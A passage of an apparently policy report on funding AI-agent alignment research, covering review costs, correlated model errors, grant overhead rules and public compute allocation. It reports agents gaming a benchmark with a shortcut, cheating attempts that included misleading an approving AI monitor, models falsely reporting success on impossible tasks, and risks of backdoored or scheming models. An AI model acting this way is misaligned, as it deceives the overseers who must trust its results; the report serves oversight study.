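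The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those of the human teams, but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they needed to start again.

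Both agents finished with more than half their API credits unspent, so a larger grant would have made no difference. It might have helped if a researcher had checked the work on the first day and told the agent to keep exploring, but Kirgis and colleagues didn't test that.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and because they had their own answers to the same questions. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

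In safety research that has no score to measure results, a wrong answer that looks right could do more harm than a rejected paper, because a rejection at least makes the failure visible.

### Results from newer models

AI companies have already replaced most of the models in these studies. In *TasteVal*, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months. If both trends continue, agents will soon match today's results much more cheaply, but it will be longer before they produce much better ones.

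In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reach a similar view of the pace of progress. They add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

In the most recent tests, models still fall short on less structured work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. In November the group tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met its standard for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

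In the same month, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research problems. Agents had 12 hours and had to develop their own experiments and measures of success, as researchers do when a field has no agreed benchmark. All five models fell short of the target.

### What $240,000 buys

A funder with $240,000 for an alignment project could buy 1,600 hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour, which is 40 weeks of full-time work. At $22 an hour, including computing for experiments, the same money would buy about 10,900 agent-hours, nearly seven times as many. The true ratio is a little higher because the $150 doesn't include the researcher's computing.

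How much agents achieve for the money, compared with human researchers, has varied widely between studies. On weak-to-strong supervision, agents scored four times as high as humans for a similar cost. In *TasteVal*, an agent did better than the best expert at about a thirtieth of the cost. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents produced no paper that the reviewers would accept, even though they had money to spare.

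Even on a problem that suits agents, results don't improve in proportion to the hours spent. The $240,000 would pay for the April experiment 13 times over, but the agents in that experiment had already reached 0.97 out of a possible 1, so more hours on that problem could add at most 0.03. To use the money well, the funder would need a dozen more problems of the same kind, and people would have to find them and design the tests.

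The funder could instead spend $180,000 on ten runs the size of April's and $60,000 on people. The $60,000 would buy 400 hours of human time, or 40 hours per run, to choose the problem, build the tests and examine the results. Forty hours is probably not enough, since the two researchers in April seem to have spent nearly three times that on the human baseline alone.

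## The case for paying people to check AI research

In Anthropic's experiments, agents searched for methods, while people chose the problems, built the tests and looked for cheating. Only the searching keeps getting cheaper. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to spend more on the human work. They argue that a large body of automated research could persuade everyone that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if no agent tried to deceive anyone.

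### How research can mislead without sabotage

The argument starts from a plan, proposed by several alignment researchers, to have today's agents help align the next generation of AI. Once people judged that generation safe, it would help align the one after, and so on. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which has to be accurate as well as reassuring. If assessors give each of a hundred systems a 1% risk of scheming, about one should turn out to be scheming.

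Judging how far separate pieces of evidence share a weakness is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten reassuring papers that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten fail at once, even if every experiment in them was sound. Comparing the papers in pairs won't always expose the problem, because a group can share a weakness that doesn't show up in any pair.

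People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's drafts contain 100 errors and reviewers would spot 80 of them. Training that eliminates those 80 makes the work much better, but the reviewers won't spot the 20 that remain.

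Agents may also make errors that people rarely make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model under study. A reviewer might not look for this mistake because a human researcher is unlikely to make it. Agents with the same weights and training could repeat it across hundreds of experiments, and reviewers with hundreds of reports to read would have less time for each. Eventually agents might rely on concepts that no person can understand.

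Most of this is reasoning rather than measurement. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. This behavior was easy to catch because the testers knew the tasks had no solution. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study also had little trouble seeing that the agents' papers were bad, but they had spent months on the same questions, and few reviewers will know a subject that well. For now, the claim about hidden errors is mainly a forecast about more capable agents.

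Readers could guard against false confidence by giving less weight to anything an agent wrote, but a funder might then pay for a thousand papers and learn about as much as from ten good ones.

### Claims that nobody can safely test

Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, explains why alignment researchers may be unable to learn by trial and error. Drug researchers can learn a little from a petri dish at no risk, or a lot from a patient who may die if the drug fails. A company trying to make its AI more profitable faces a milder version of that choice, since it can release a product and count the sales. Alignment researchers can't safely test a superintelligence that may be misaligned by releasing it.

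Griffin leaves open whether alignment researchers can find tests that are both fairly safe and fairly direct. Testing weaker models is one safe option, and much current research relies on it. But a weak model may behave well only because it can't do much harm, so someone still has to judge whether the result will hold for a stronger one.

When nobody can test a claim directly, a checker can still examine how the researchers reached it. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. For example, a reader deciding whether to trust a string theory textbook can work through the equations or find out who wrote it and how. Grant-makers rely heavily on the second method when they look at an applicant's track record and institution.

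There is usually good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do honest research, but Carlsmith points out that such evidence is harder to get for an AI system. A checker can study how the system behaves on tasks with known answers, or look inside it for signs of deception, but both methods are immature. Until these methods improve, checkers will have to spend more time on the output itself.

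Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues. He thinks people can evaluate experimental alignment research about as well as they evaluate biology or physics, and that agents could then use this research to improve how everything else is checked. He worries most about conceptual work, such as overall strategies and safety arguments, which people evaluate mainly by thinking and arguing about it. The disagreement depends largely on how much conceptual work is needed before agents can do alignment research as well as the best people. Carlsmith guesses that people could do most of that work themselves. But he accepts that someone must even then combine the experimental evidence into a single judgement of risk, which is the step Bowkis and colleagues trust least.

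### What a score can replace

Chen and colleagues reply that many alignment failures already have benchmarks, which give agents less opportunity to persuade a human judge with a plausible argument. They consider research on these failures comparatively safe to automate.

A good score can come from the wrong method. In Anthropic's April experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct. It told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. The result therefore gave no information about how a weak supervisor can train a strong model, and Anthropic disqualified the entry. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was very low, around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.

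In the August study, eight of the 39 cheating attempts involved misleading the AI monitor that approved each method. One agent planned to pass off forbidden training data as "a generic pressure pattern". None of the eight reached the top three on its leaderboard, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

Scores also cover only failures that somebody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues list rare failures, new failures, and failures that appear only after days of work as gaps. Where benchmarks exist, a score can save experts from reading every method, but experts first have to build a test that is hard to cheat.

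### What proof can replace

Mathematical proofs can be checked without relying on any AI system's judgement. Mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct, and a computer can verify one written in a formal language. If an AI agent proves a theorem about a training method, the funder needs hardly any expert time to confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

Somebody still has to decide whether a proof's assumptions describe a real AI system. A theorem about an idealised learner may have little relevance to a network with billions of parameters, and no proof checker can determine whether it does. Bowkis and colleagues raise a related problem with debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue and a person judges one crucial step. Debate suits a chain of deductions, where one wrong step is enough to refute the argument, but a safety assessment combines many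 uncertain and correlated pieces of evidence, and existing methods have no good rule for combining them.

Theorists might one day find a general argument for when people can trust automated safety work. *Automation collapse*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, acknowledges that no well-developed argument of this kind existed when it appeared. Theory is therefore worth public money, but it can't yet replace reviewers.

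### What AI checkers can do

AI systems can take over part of the checking, especially rejecting bad work. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie and Ye (2026) built a filter that searches a solution for errors and then checks whether each one is real and serious. They tuned it to reject very few good solutions. On competition and research problems, it left people with 46% fewer bad solutions to review, on average, than a vote among several AI judges did. It also found errors in published papers, and the papers' authors confirmed them.

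A similar filter would have worked on the two papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study, because the AI reviewers never accepted a draft across dozens of rounds of revision. But both papers were plainly poor, so the study can't show whether AI reviewers would catch a subtle error in a good paper.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of good papers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating criticisms of 82 papers from the *Nature* family of journals. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were unlike any that the human reviewers made, so an AI reviewer added something new. Extra AI reviewers would probably add less, because pairs of them overlapped in 21% of their points, compared with 3.1% for pairs of people. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, and somebody would have to spend time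 dismissing those.

### The bill for checking 200 methods

In a hypothetical example using prices from the experiments above, five agents work for 48 hours on one alignment failure, as in the August study, and produce 200 candidate methods. The agents cost $960 and the experiment compute costs $250, for a total of about $1,200. An expert who charges $150 an hour then spends four hours reading the code and logs for each method.

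| What the expert checks | Hours | Cost | Compared with the agents' bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 methods | 800 | $120,000 | 99 times |
| The 117 methods left after an AI filter | 468 | $70,200 | 58 times |
| The ten best on a held-out test | 40 | $6,000 | 5 times |
| The same ten, with 20 hours each to rebuild and retest them | 200 | $30,000 | 25 times |

The second row assumes that 180 of the methods are useless and that a filter removes 46% of those 180. Nie and Ye measured the 46% relative to a simpler AI filter, so the saving here is only a rough guide.

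Checking all 200 methods at four hours each would take one expert 20 weeks, after a run that took two days. Four hours may be too few. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because each needed days of an expert's time. At two days per method, checking all 200 would cost $480,000.

The held-out test makes the biggest difference, because it lets the expert ignore 190 methods. Without a score, an expert can't rule out results this way. The funder could pay to check everything, accept the risk of checking only a sample, or ask for fewer results. It would usually make sense to decide first how many results people can check, then buy enough agent time to produce about that many.

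Anthropic's April run cost $18,000, including experiment compute, and paying reviewers to spend four hours on each of 200 methods would cost nearly seven times as much. The ratio would be lower for more expensive experiments, and in research on very large models, compute could cost more than the reviewers.

### Reviewers and replication teams

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that automated alignment research depends mainly on building capable institutions. A public funder is well placed to pay for such institutions, starting with professional reviewers.

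One reviewer per result would be a weak check. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that human reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters planted in manuscripts, and that training helped little. If two reviewers each found a third of the errors independently, together they would find 56%, and three would find 70%. Real reviewers share some blind spots, so the true figures would be lower.

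A funder could measure its own reviewers in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. This would show what kinds of error reviewers miss and whether another reviewer is worth the salary.

Permanent posts are probably better than fees for each review. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that better automated checking reduces what a person gains by learning to check research. Fewer people would then learn to do it, though a funder would still need them when the automated checker failed. But salaries can't fix all five of the bottlenecks in human supervision that the UK AI Security Institute lists. More reviewers would relieve the shortages of attention and expertise, but they could all share the same biased judgement,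 which is another of the five.

Replication can catch errors that reading misses. Large replication projects reproduced 36% of published results in psychology and 61% in experimental economics, though most of those studies had passed peer review. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment researchers should treat every safety claim as provisional until other teams have tried to refute it, and that these attempts should be rewarded at least as much as original discoveries.

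In alignment research, a replication team could rebuild a method from its written description and try it on a different model. Agents could do much of the coding. Chen and colleagues made this easier by requiring each agent to describe its method before seeing any result, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. A funder could require the same of grantees at almost no cost, but it would need to set aside compute for the replications.

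### Private tests run by someone else

A grantee who runs the final test of its own work has an interest in the outcome, and so does a company whose model is under study. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, separated research from testing in a programme on "trojans", hidden triggers that make an AI model misbehave. According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, the programme's main research teams included Arm and SRI International. Other bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Sandia National Labs, built the datasets and analysed the results.

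According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), each team packaged its detection software into a single file and sent it to NIST for testing. NIST ran the file on AI models that the team had never seen, inside an isolated virtual machine with no internet connection, and posted the results on a public leaderboard. Teams could practise on a small public sample, and each new round was meant to be harder than the last.

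The programme's designers decided against giving the teams the test data, because a person could then have solved the problem by hand. AI agents make this precaution more important, since they can exploit a scoring server far more persistently than people can. NIST started with only six graphics processors, but it also had to generate the test models and run untrusted code safely. A funder with dozens of small grants could hardly ask every grantee to build such a system, but it could pay for one that they all use.

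### Checking with several companies' models

Having models from different companies check the same work might be a cheaper way to get independent checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this idea, finding that models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes. But it also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, and newer evidence suggests that this now matters a good deal.

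Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two chatbot replies. They converted the overlap in errors into an effective number of independent judges:

effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

A panel of n judges is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were therefore equivalent to 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges, so the second and third opinions together added less than half an independent judge. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as leading models from the same company.

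Older and smaller models may be more useful here than you would expect from their scores. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models with public weights to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the panel's majority vote improved only from 90% to 91.5% correct, and the three leading models from different companies did better without the others, at 93.3%. Nobody has shown that the same figures apply to reviewing research, which is harder than comparing chatbot replies.

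A funder should therefore have a person look at any result on which two companies' models disagree, because at least one of the models is wrong. Models that agree may both be right or may share an error, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out. That study exposed some of the shared errors by pairing each claim with its logical opposite, so that any model accepting both had to be wrong about one of them.

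Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers. For alignment research, the set could consist of past results that experts have already replicated or refuted. The set would have to stay private so that agents couldn't learn the answers, and experts would need to add new cases as the models changed.

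## How ordinary public grant rules treat AI research agents

A dedicated fund such as the Alignment Project can write its own budget rules, but most public research money comes under general rules that cover every science and were written without AI agents in mind. These rules make some purchases far cheaper for a project than others, for reasons unrelated to the research.

American universities spend federal grants under the Uniform Guidance (2 CFR Part 200), which the White House's Office of Management and Budget writes. UKRI's research councils in Britain use a different method, full economic costing. When a project buys API credits, a US university gains overhead, but a British one may lose money.

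### Which purchases carry overhead in the United States

Each large US university negotiates an overhead rate with the federal government. It applies the rate to only some of a grant's direct costs, known as the modified total direct costs:

overhead = rate × (direct costs − excluded costs)

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Modified Total Direct Cost (MTDC)* (2017) counts salaries, benefits, supplies, services and travel towards overhead. It excludes equipment, other capital spending, rental costs and most of any subaward (money that the university passes to a partner to do part of the research). The government has since raised the dollar limits but kept these categories.

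A computer can count as either equipment or a supply. Under the current rules on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, it is equipment if it lasts more than a year and costs at least $10,000, or less if the university's own accounts set a lower limit. A cheaper computer is a supply. Overhead is charged on supplies but not on equipment, so at a 55% rate a $9,900 computer takes $15,345 out of a grant, while a $10,000 computer takes $10,000.

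API credits are almost certainly a service, so they carry overhead. Cloud computing usually looks like a service too, though a university could argue that it is renting processors and that rental costs are exempt. That argument is harder to make for API credits, because the customer pays for text from a model and never controls a machine. A university can also ask the government to exempt other items if charging overhead on them would cause a "serious inequity". A project with one researcher and $500,000 of credits might make a good test case.

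### One $300,000 budget spent three ways

Suppose a researcher has $300,000, including overhead at 55%, and can spend it all on a postdoc, API credits or servers that qualify as equipment. For a postdoc or API credits, the direct costs are $300,000 ÷ 1.55, or about $194,000.

| Choice | Left for the project | Overhead for the university | What the project gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A postdoc | $193,548 | $106,452 | 29 months of work, at $80,000 a year for salary and benefits |
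| API credits | $193,548 | $106,452 | About 48,400 agent-hours at $4, with no computing for experiments |
| Servers at $10,000 or more each | $300,000 | $0 | Processors for experiments, or for running agents whose weights are public |

The $80,000 is an assumption, and the $4 comes from the August study by Chen and colleagues. At the rate from Anthropic's April experiment, $22 per agent-hour including experiment compute, the second row would be about 8,800 agent-hours. That estimate assumes the project rents its processors as a service and that overhead is added to the cost.

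The rules reward the researcher for buying servers instead of credits, because a dollar of the grant buys a dollar of hardware but only 65 cents of credits. Even if a dollar of credits produced 30% more useful research than a dollar of servers, the researcher would do better with servers. The grant could buy either $300,000 of servers or $194,000 of credits, and those credits would be worth as much to the project as about $252,000 of servers.

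The university, unlike the researcher, is better off financially if the project buys credits rather than servers. It collects $106,452 in overhead on credits but nothing on servers, which it still has to house, power and cool. It would also rather have credits than a postdoc, who brings in the same overhead but needs a desk, laboratory space and a payroll record. Hiring a person is therefore never the best financial choice for either the researcher or the university, even though people may be what the project lacks most.

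How much a researcher gains by buying servers instead of credits depends on how the funder sets its limit. NIH often caps direct costs and pays overhead on top, so the researcher has the same amount to spend either way. The funder then has the incentive to prefer equipment, because it pays $465,000 for $300,000 of credits but only $300,000 for the same value of equipment.

A university now charges overhead on only the first $50,000 of each subaward. If it passed the work to a small non-profit, it would keep $27,500 and hand over $272,500. A non-profit without a negotiated rate can charge 15% overhead, which would leave about $237,000 for credits, or 22% more than the university could buy itself. The non-profit would have to do real research with the money, because a purchase through a middleman is not a subaward. But a funder could get more agent time from the same budget by changing who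 receives the grant.

### The dispute over the 55%

The size of these effects depends on the institution's overhead rate, which the federal government has tried to cut. In February 2025 NIH announced that it would pay every institution 15% for overhead, whatever rate the institution had negotiated. States, universities and medical schools sued. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the change, and in January 2026 an appeals court upheld the decision.

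The rules may also change. In June, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) prepared a marked-up copy of Part 200 for an alert about the Office of Management and Budget. Applicants should check which version applies to their award before they rely on an exemption.

At 15%, the $300,000 would buy about $261,000 of credits, or 87 cents of credits per grant dollar instead of 65. Servers would still have an advantage, but the choice between agents and equipment would be more neutral. The lower rate would also take about $67,000 away from the university on this one grant, and some of that money pays for the computing staff, security reviews and accounts that an agent-heavy project needs.

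### Why a British university may lose money on credits

British universities calculate a project's overhead by adding up the staff time it needs, in full-time equivalents, and multiplying the total by fixed rates for buildings and general costs, as Imperial College London's *Introduction to Costing and Pricing* explains. Only researchers' time counts, whether or not the grant pays them. A project therefore brings in overhead for an unpaid visiting professor's time but not for £100,000 of API credits.

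The research councils pay 80% of the full economic cost, and the university has to find the rest, according to UKRI's *Costs you can apply for*. The missing 20% is easier to cover when much of the cost is a share of buildings the university already owns than when it is API credits, because the company selling the credits must be paid in full.

Suppose for simplicity that a full-time researcher costs £50,000 a year in salary and another £50,000 in overhead. A project that employs one researcher for a year then has a full economic cost of £100,000. The council pays £80,000, which covers the salary and leaves £30,000 towards overhead. A project with a tenth of a researcher's time, at £10,000 including overhead, and £90,000 of credits has the same full economic cost. The council again pays £80,000, but the salary and credits come to £95,000, so the university has to find £15,000 in cash and gets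 nothing towards its overhead.

Any item that costs £25,000 or more, including a computer, is capital equipment and needs a written justification, according to UKRI's *Equipment*. The threshold used to be £10,000. Cheaper machines, software licences and high-specification laptops count as other project costs, but standard laptops have to come out of the university's general costs, according to UKRI's *Other costs*. API credits dedicated to one project would probably fit best with software licences. General costs also pay for central computing, according to RCUK, which coordinated the research councils before UKRI. A project with few staff and many agents could then use a university cluster heavily and contribute very little to its upkeep.

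| Purchase | Does it add overhead in the US? | Does it add overhead in the UK? |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's salary | Yes | Yes, according to time worked |
| Computer for $5,000 or £5,000 | Usually | No |
| Server for $50,000 or £50,000 | No | No |
| Cloud computing | Usually | No |
| API credits | Almost certainly | No |

UKRI could remove most of the British problem without redesigning its system, because it already funds some costs, called exceptions, at 100%. If it classed API credits as exceptions, the university in the second project would get £98,000, which is £3,000 more than its bills. Funders could also avoid the problem by giving computing time in kind, because the university would never receive a bill.

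### Moving money and buying quickly

A group that learns in its second month that agents are working well may want to move money from salaries to credits for running them. Under the Uniform Guidance, a federal agency can require approval on larger awards once such transfers exceed 10% of the budget. On a $1 million grant, that threshold is $100,000, which twenty agents running around the clock at $22 an hour each would spend in about nine and a half days.

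Many agencies waive the 10% rule for research grants, but they still require approval for a change in the project's aims. Replacing three postdocs with one postdoc and fifty agents could look like such a change, even if the scientific question stayed the same. An applicant can reduce this risk by describing both staffing plans in the proposal and stating what result would lead the team to switch.

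Purchasing is probably the more common obstacle. A US university can make small purchases without comparing suppliers. The limit was $3,000 in the 2017 rules and is now at least $10,000. Twenty agents would spend $10,560 in a day. Above the limit, the university has to collect several quotes, and for the largest purchases it has to run a formal competition. Collecting quotes is a sensible safeguard for products that change slowly, such as laboratory gloves, but by the time an office has compared three AI companies' prices and reviewed their data protection terms, at least one of the companies may have replaced its model.

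A university could avoid most of the delay by negotiating contracts with several AI companies in advance and letting any project use them. That would also make it easier to repeat an experiment with a second company's agents. Buying a large stock of credits at the start is riskier, because a federal grant can pay only for what the project needs, and an auditor may reject the cost of unused credits. Federal grantees can usually draw money as they need it, whereas the Alignment Project pays in arrears.

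Record-keeping should be easy. The US federal cost principles, reproduced in NADO's *Grant Cost Allowability* (2024), require "adequate documentation" of costs, and a supplier's usage records show to the cent what each agent cost. In Britain, UKRI's *Directly incurred costs* requires timesheets or similar records from staff who divide their time between projects. Agents' logs are at least as detailed, but they don't show whether the spending was sensible, since an agent can keep repeating the same failed experiment with every cost documented.

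### Who answers for what an agent does

Public grants make a named person responsible for the research and measure that person's involvement mainly in time. A US grantee needs approval to replace the principal investigator, or for that person to leave the project for more than three months or cut their time on it by a quarter. UKRI counts a full year of a person's time as at most 1,650 hours (37.5 hours a week for 44 weeks), which an agent running continuously can work in about ten weeks.

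Time was a fair measure of supervision when a professor supervised four or five people, because the amount of work to supervise could not grow very fast, as it can with agents. An investigator who gives a project one day a week may supervise two agents in March and fifty in April, and wouldn't need anyone's approval because the hours haven't changed. Each agent would get a twenty-fifth of the attention it had before.

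The rules on misconduct don't settle whether an investigator is responsible when an AI agent invents a result. US federal policy treats fabricating or falsifying results as misconduct if someone does it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and it excludes honest error. An agent has no employer or career, so the usual penalties don't work on it. An investigator who publishes the invented result in good faith may have made an honest mistake, but a university might call it reckless if the investigator never looked at the agent's logs.

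The amount of checking required will depend on what a careful researcher would know about agents, and researchers now know quite a lot. Chen and colleagues caught 39 attempts to cheat in about 1,600 runs. An investigator who pays for 1,600 runs and reports the best result without checking for cheating would find it hard to claim they didn't know the risk. But few people could read every line of 1,600 logs, and requiring them to do so would remove most of the reason for using agents.

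A funder could make the investigator's duty clearer by using the grant agreement to ask them to state which results a person had reproduced, which had passed a held-out test and which nobody had checked, and to keep the complete logs for an agreed period. The investigator would then be responsible for the accuracy of that statement, which one person can realistically guarantee. The statement would also help readers decide how far to rely on each result.

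### Too many applications

AI also affects how funders choose projects. James Wilsdon and Geraint Rees of University College London studied 12 funders and found that applications rose by 57% between the launch of ChatGPT and the end of 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026). Rees expects agents to make this worse, since they can write and submit applications with almost no effort from the researcher.

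The Innovation and Research Caucus' *Rebuilding the Assessment System* reports that four in five applicants to Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds businesses, now use generative AI. Writing a plausible bid has become much easier, but assessing one has not. Rees also worries that AI improves the weakest proposals but not the best, making it harder for reviewers to tell an excellent idea from an acceptable one.

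AI is only part of the reason that competition has grown. UKRI's applications rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. That period began well before ChatGPT was released. The fall in grants alone would cut a 30% success rate to 15%, and the rise in applications would cut it further, to about 8%.

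In July 2025, NIH responded by making applications ineligible if AI had substantially developed them. From that September, it also limited each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year. One investigator had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Wilsdon and Rees call bans on AI-developed applications "impossible to enforce", according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, and Rees points out that AI-text detectors produce many false positives.

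NIH can easily enforce its limit of six applications per investigator per year because it only has to count them. But few investigators had been submitting more than six, so the limit mostly stops extreme cases. If a thousand researchers went from one application a year to two, NIH would have a thousand more to review, and none of those researchers would be near the limit.

Salmon (2026) explains in *The challenges of grant assessment reform* that British funders more often limit the number of applications from each institution. One recent UKRI competition for doctoral training accepted a single application from each lead organisation. Such limits shift selection to universities, which may have less experience of it and may choose less fairly. They could particularly disadvantage alignment research. A university allowed one application to a general AI competition might well choose an established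 professor of machine learning over a newcomer with an unusual safety proposal, and the funder would never see the newcomer's proposal.

UKRI announced in September 2026 that it would use such limits more actively from October, as one of eight measures to make decisions faster. Another measure, interviews for higher-risk awards, would suit agent-heavy projects because an applicant can have a model write the proposal but has to explain in person how the team would notice an agent cheating. UKRI also plans to fund government priorities through larger and longer awards. That will cut the number of applications, but it won't suit a group that needs a small grant quickly to run agents for a month and then decide what to do next.

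Rees wants funders to rely more on a researcher's track record, which agents can't simulate. That would probably keep out many AI-generated applications, but also the newcomers that the Alignment Project set out to attract.

### The call in which AI rejected half the proposals

Funders can also use AI to read proposals that AI helped write. In June, CRANE (2026), a UKRI-supported network of cybersecurity researchers, invited proposals for pilot projects of up to nine months. It had about £580,000 and offered at most £50,000 per project. In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half the proposals before any person read them. After academics criticized this, CRANE agreed to review every application again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’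 to be reassessed* (2026).

CRANE had some justification for what it did. It had told applicants that it might use AI tools in the "initial assessment", and it let them use AI in writing their proposals. It had promised decisions six weeks after the deadline, in the middle of summer, and it drew its reviewers from its own members. For grants as small as £10,000, a full set of expert reviews can cost a noticeable part of the award. CRANE still planned to have people rank the remaining proposals.

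The applicants had the better argument, because CRANE had also promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that panel members would make the final ranking decisions. A proposal rejected without anyone reading it had no accountable reviewer, and the panel did not make the final decision on it. UKRI itself had only planned a trial on past applications, to compare an AI system's conclusions with people's decisions. UKRI and other large British funders also forbid their reviewers to put confidential applications into generative AI tools. They repeated this rule in June 2026 when they revised the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement* (2023). The rule applies to individual reviewers and doesn't stop a funder from using its own secure system, but applicants could reasonably have expected a person to read their work.

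The saving was probably small as well. CRANE's number of applicants isn't public, but suppose it had 100 and three reviewers would each have spent two hours on every proposal, at £60 an hour. The reviews would have cost £36,000, or 6% of the fund. Rejecting half by machine would have saved £18,000, and CRANE has now had to start again.

A Spanish foundation, La Caixa, has used AI more cautiously for three years. In its 2025 round, algorithms trained on earlier successful applications marked 122 of 714 proposals as unlikely to succeed. Two people checked each of those and reinstated 46, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. Without the check, La Caixa would have wrongly rejected 38% of the marked proposals, in its own reviewers' judgment. Some of the 46 would have failed at the next stage anyway. But La Caixa's algorithms marked only the weakest 17%, while CRANE's tool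 rejected 50%, and a tool that rejects a larger share is likely to reject more proposals worth funding.

The Innovation and Research Caucus' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), an evidence review for UKRI, accepts AI for sorting and pre-screening but advises against using it for peer review or final decisions. An automatic rejection is a final decision, even though CRANE called its use of AI an initial assessment, which sounds like sorting or pre-screening.

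Alignment funders have two further reasons to be cautious about screening proposals with an algorithm. They have few past winning proposals to train it on, and those would reflect the methods popular today. They also receive proposals to expose faults in particular companies' models, and the screening tool may run on one of those models.

Human checks on rejected proposals would cost funders very little. If a tool had marked half of the Alignment Project's 800 applications for rejection, two people could each have spent ten minutes on every one of those 400. That would have taken about 133 hours of work in total, or $20,000 at $150 an hour.

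## Public computing programmes and how they share out machine time

A funder can avoid much of the trouble with overhead and purchasing by giving researchers computer time instead of money to rent it. Several governments already run such programmes, and their rules are the nearest existing model for sharing out agent time.

### Credits and exchange rates in ACCESS

ACCESS, an NSF programme, allocates time on research computers across the United States. Between its launch in September 2022 and June 2026, 58,952 people received an allocation, according to ACCESS's *Impact* (2026). They could choose from 55 machines and other resources.

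Most researchers apply for credits, then exchange them for time on a particular machine. ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* sets one credit at about an hour on one processor core, or a gigabyte of storage. An hour on a graphics processor (GPU), which most AI work needs, takes more credits, at a fixed rate for each machine. The centre that runs the machine can refuse the exchange if it is too busy or the work is unsuitable, so credits don't guarantee time on any one computer.

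The amount of paperwork depends on the size of the request. ACCESS's *Use credits* gives the limits for four tiers:

| Tier | Credit limit | What the applicant writes | Usual time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | An abstract | Two weeks |
| Discover | 1.5 million | One page | Two weeks |
| Accelerate | 3 million | Three to five pages | Two weeks |
| Maximize | No limit, and no credits: applicants ask for time on named machines | A full proposal | A panel meets twice a year |

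A graduate student can lead a project in the two smallest ACCESS tiers, and nobody needs a grant to apply. If a funder has already judged the science, ACCESS reviewers don't judge it again. They check only that the methods are appropriate, that the planned computations would answer the question and that the project would use the machine efficiently. An alignment funder could save time in the same way, by reviewing a project once and then using a much quicker process to decide how many agent-hours it gets.

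Researchers in ACCESS's three smaller tiers receive up to half their credits at the start and can claim the rest after submitting a progress report of at most three pages. ACCESS usually decides on the second half within two weeks, so a group whose AI agents used up the first half in five days could wait about two weeks for more credits.

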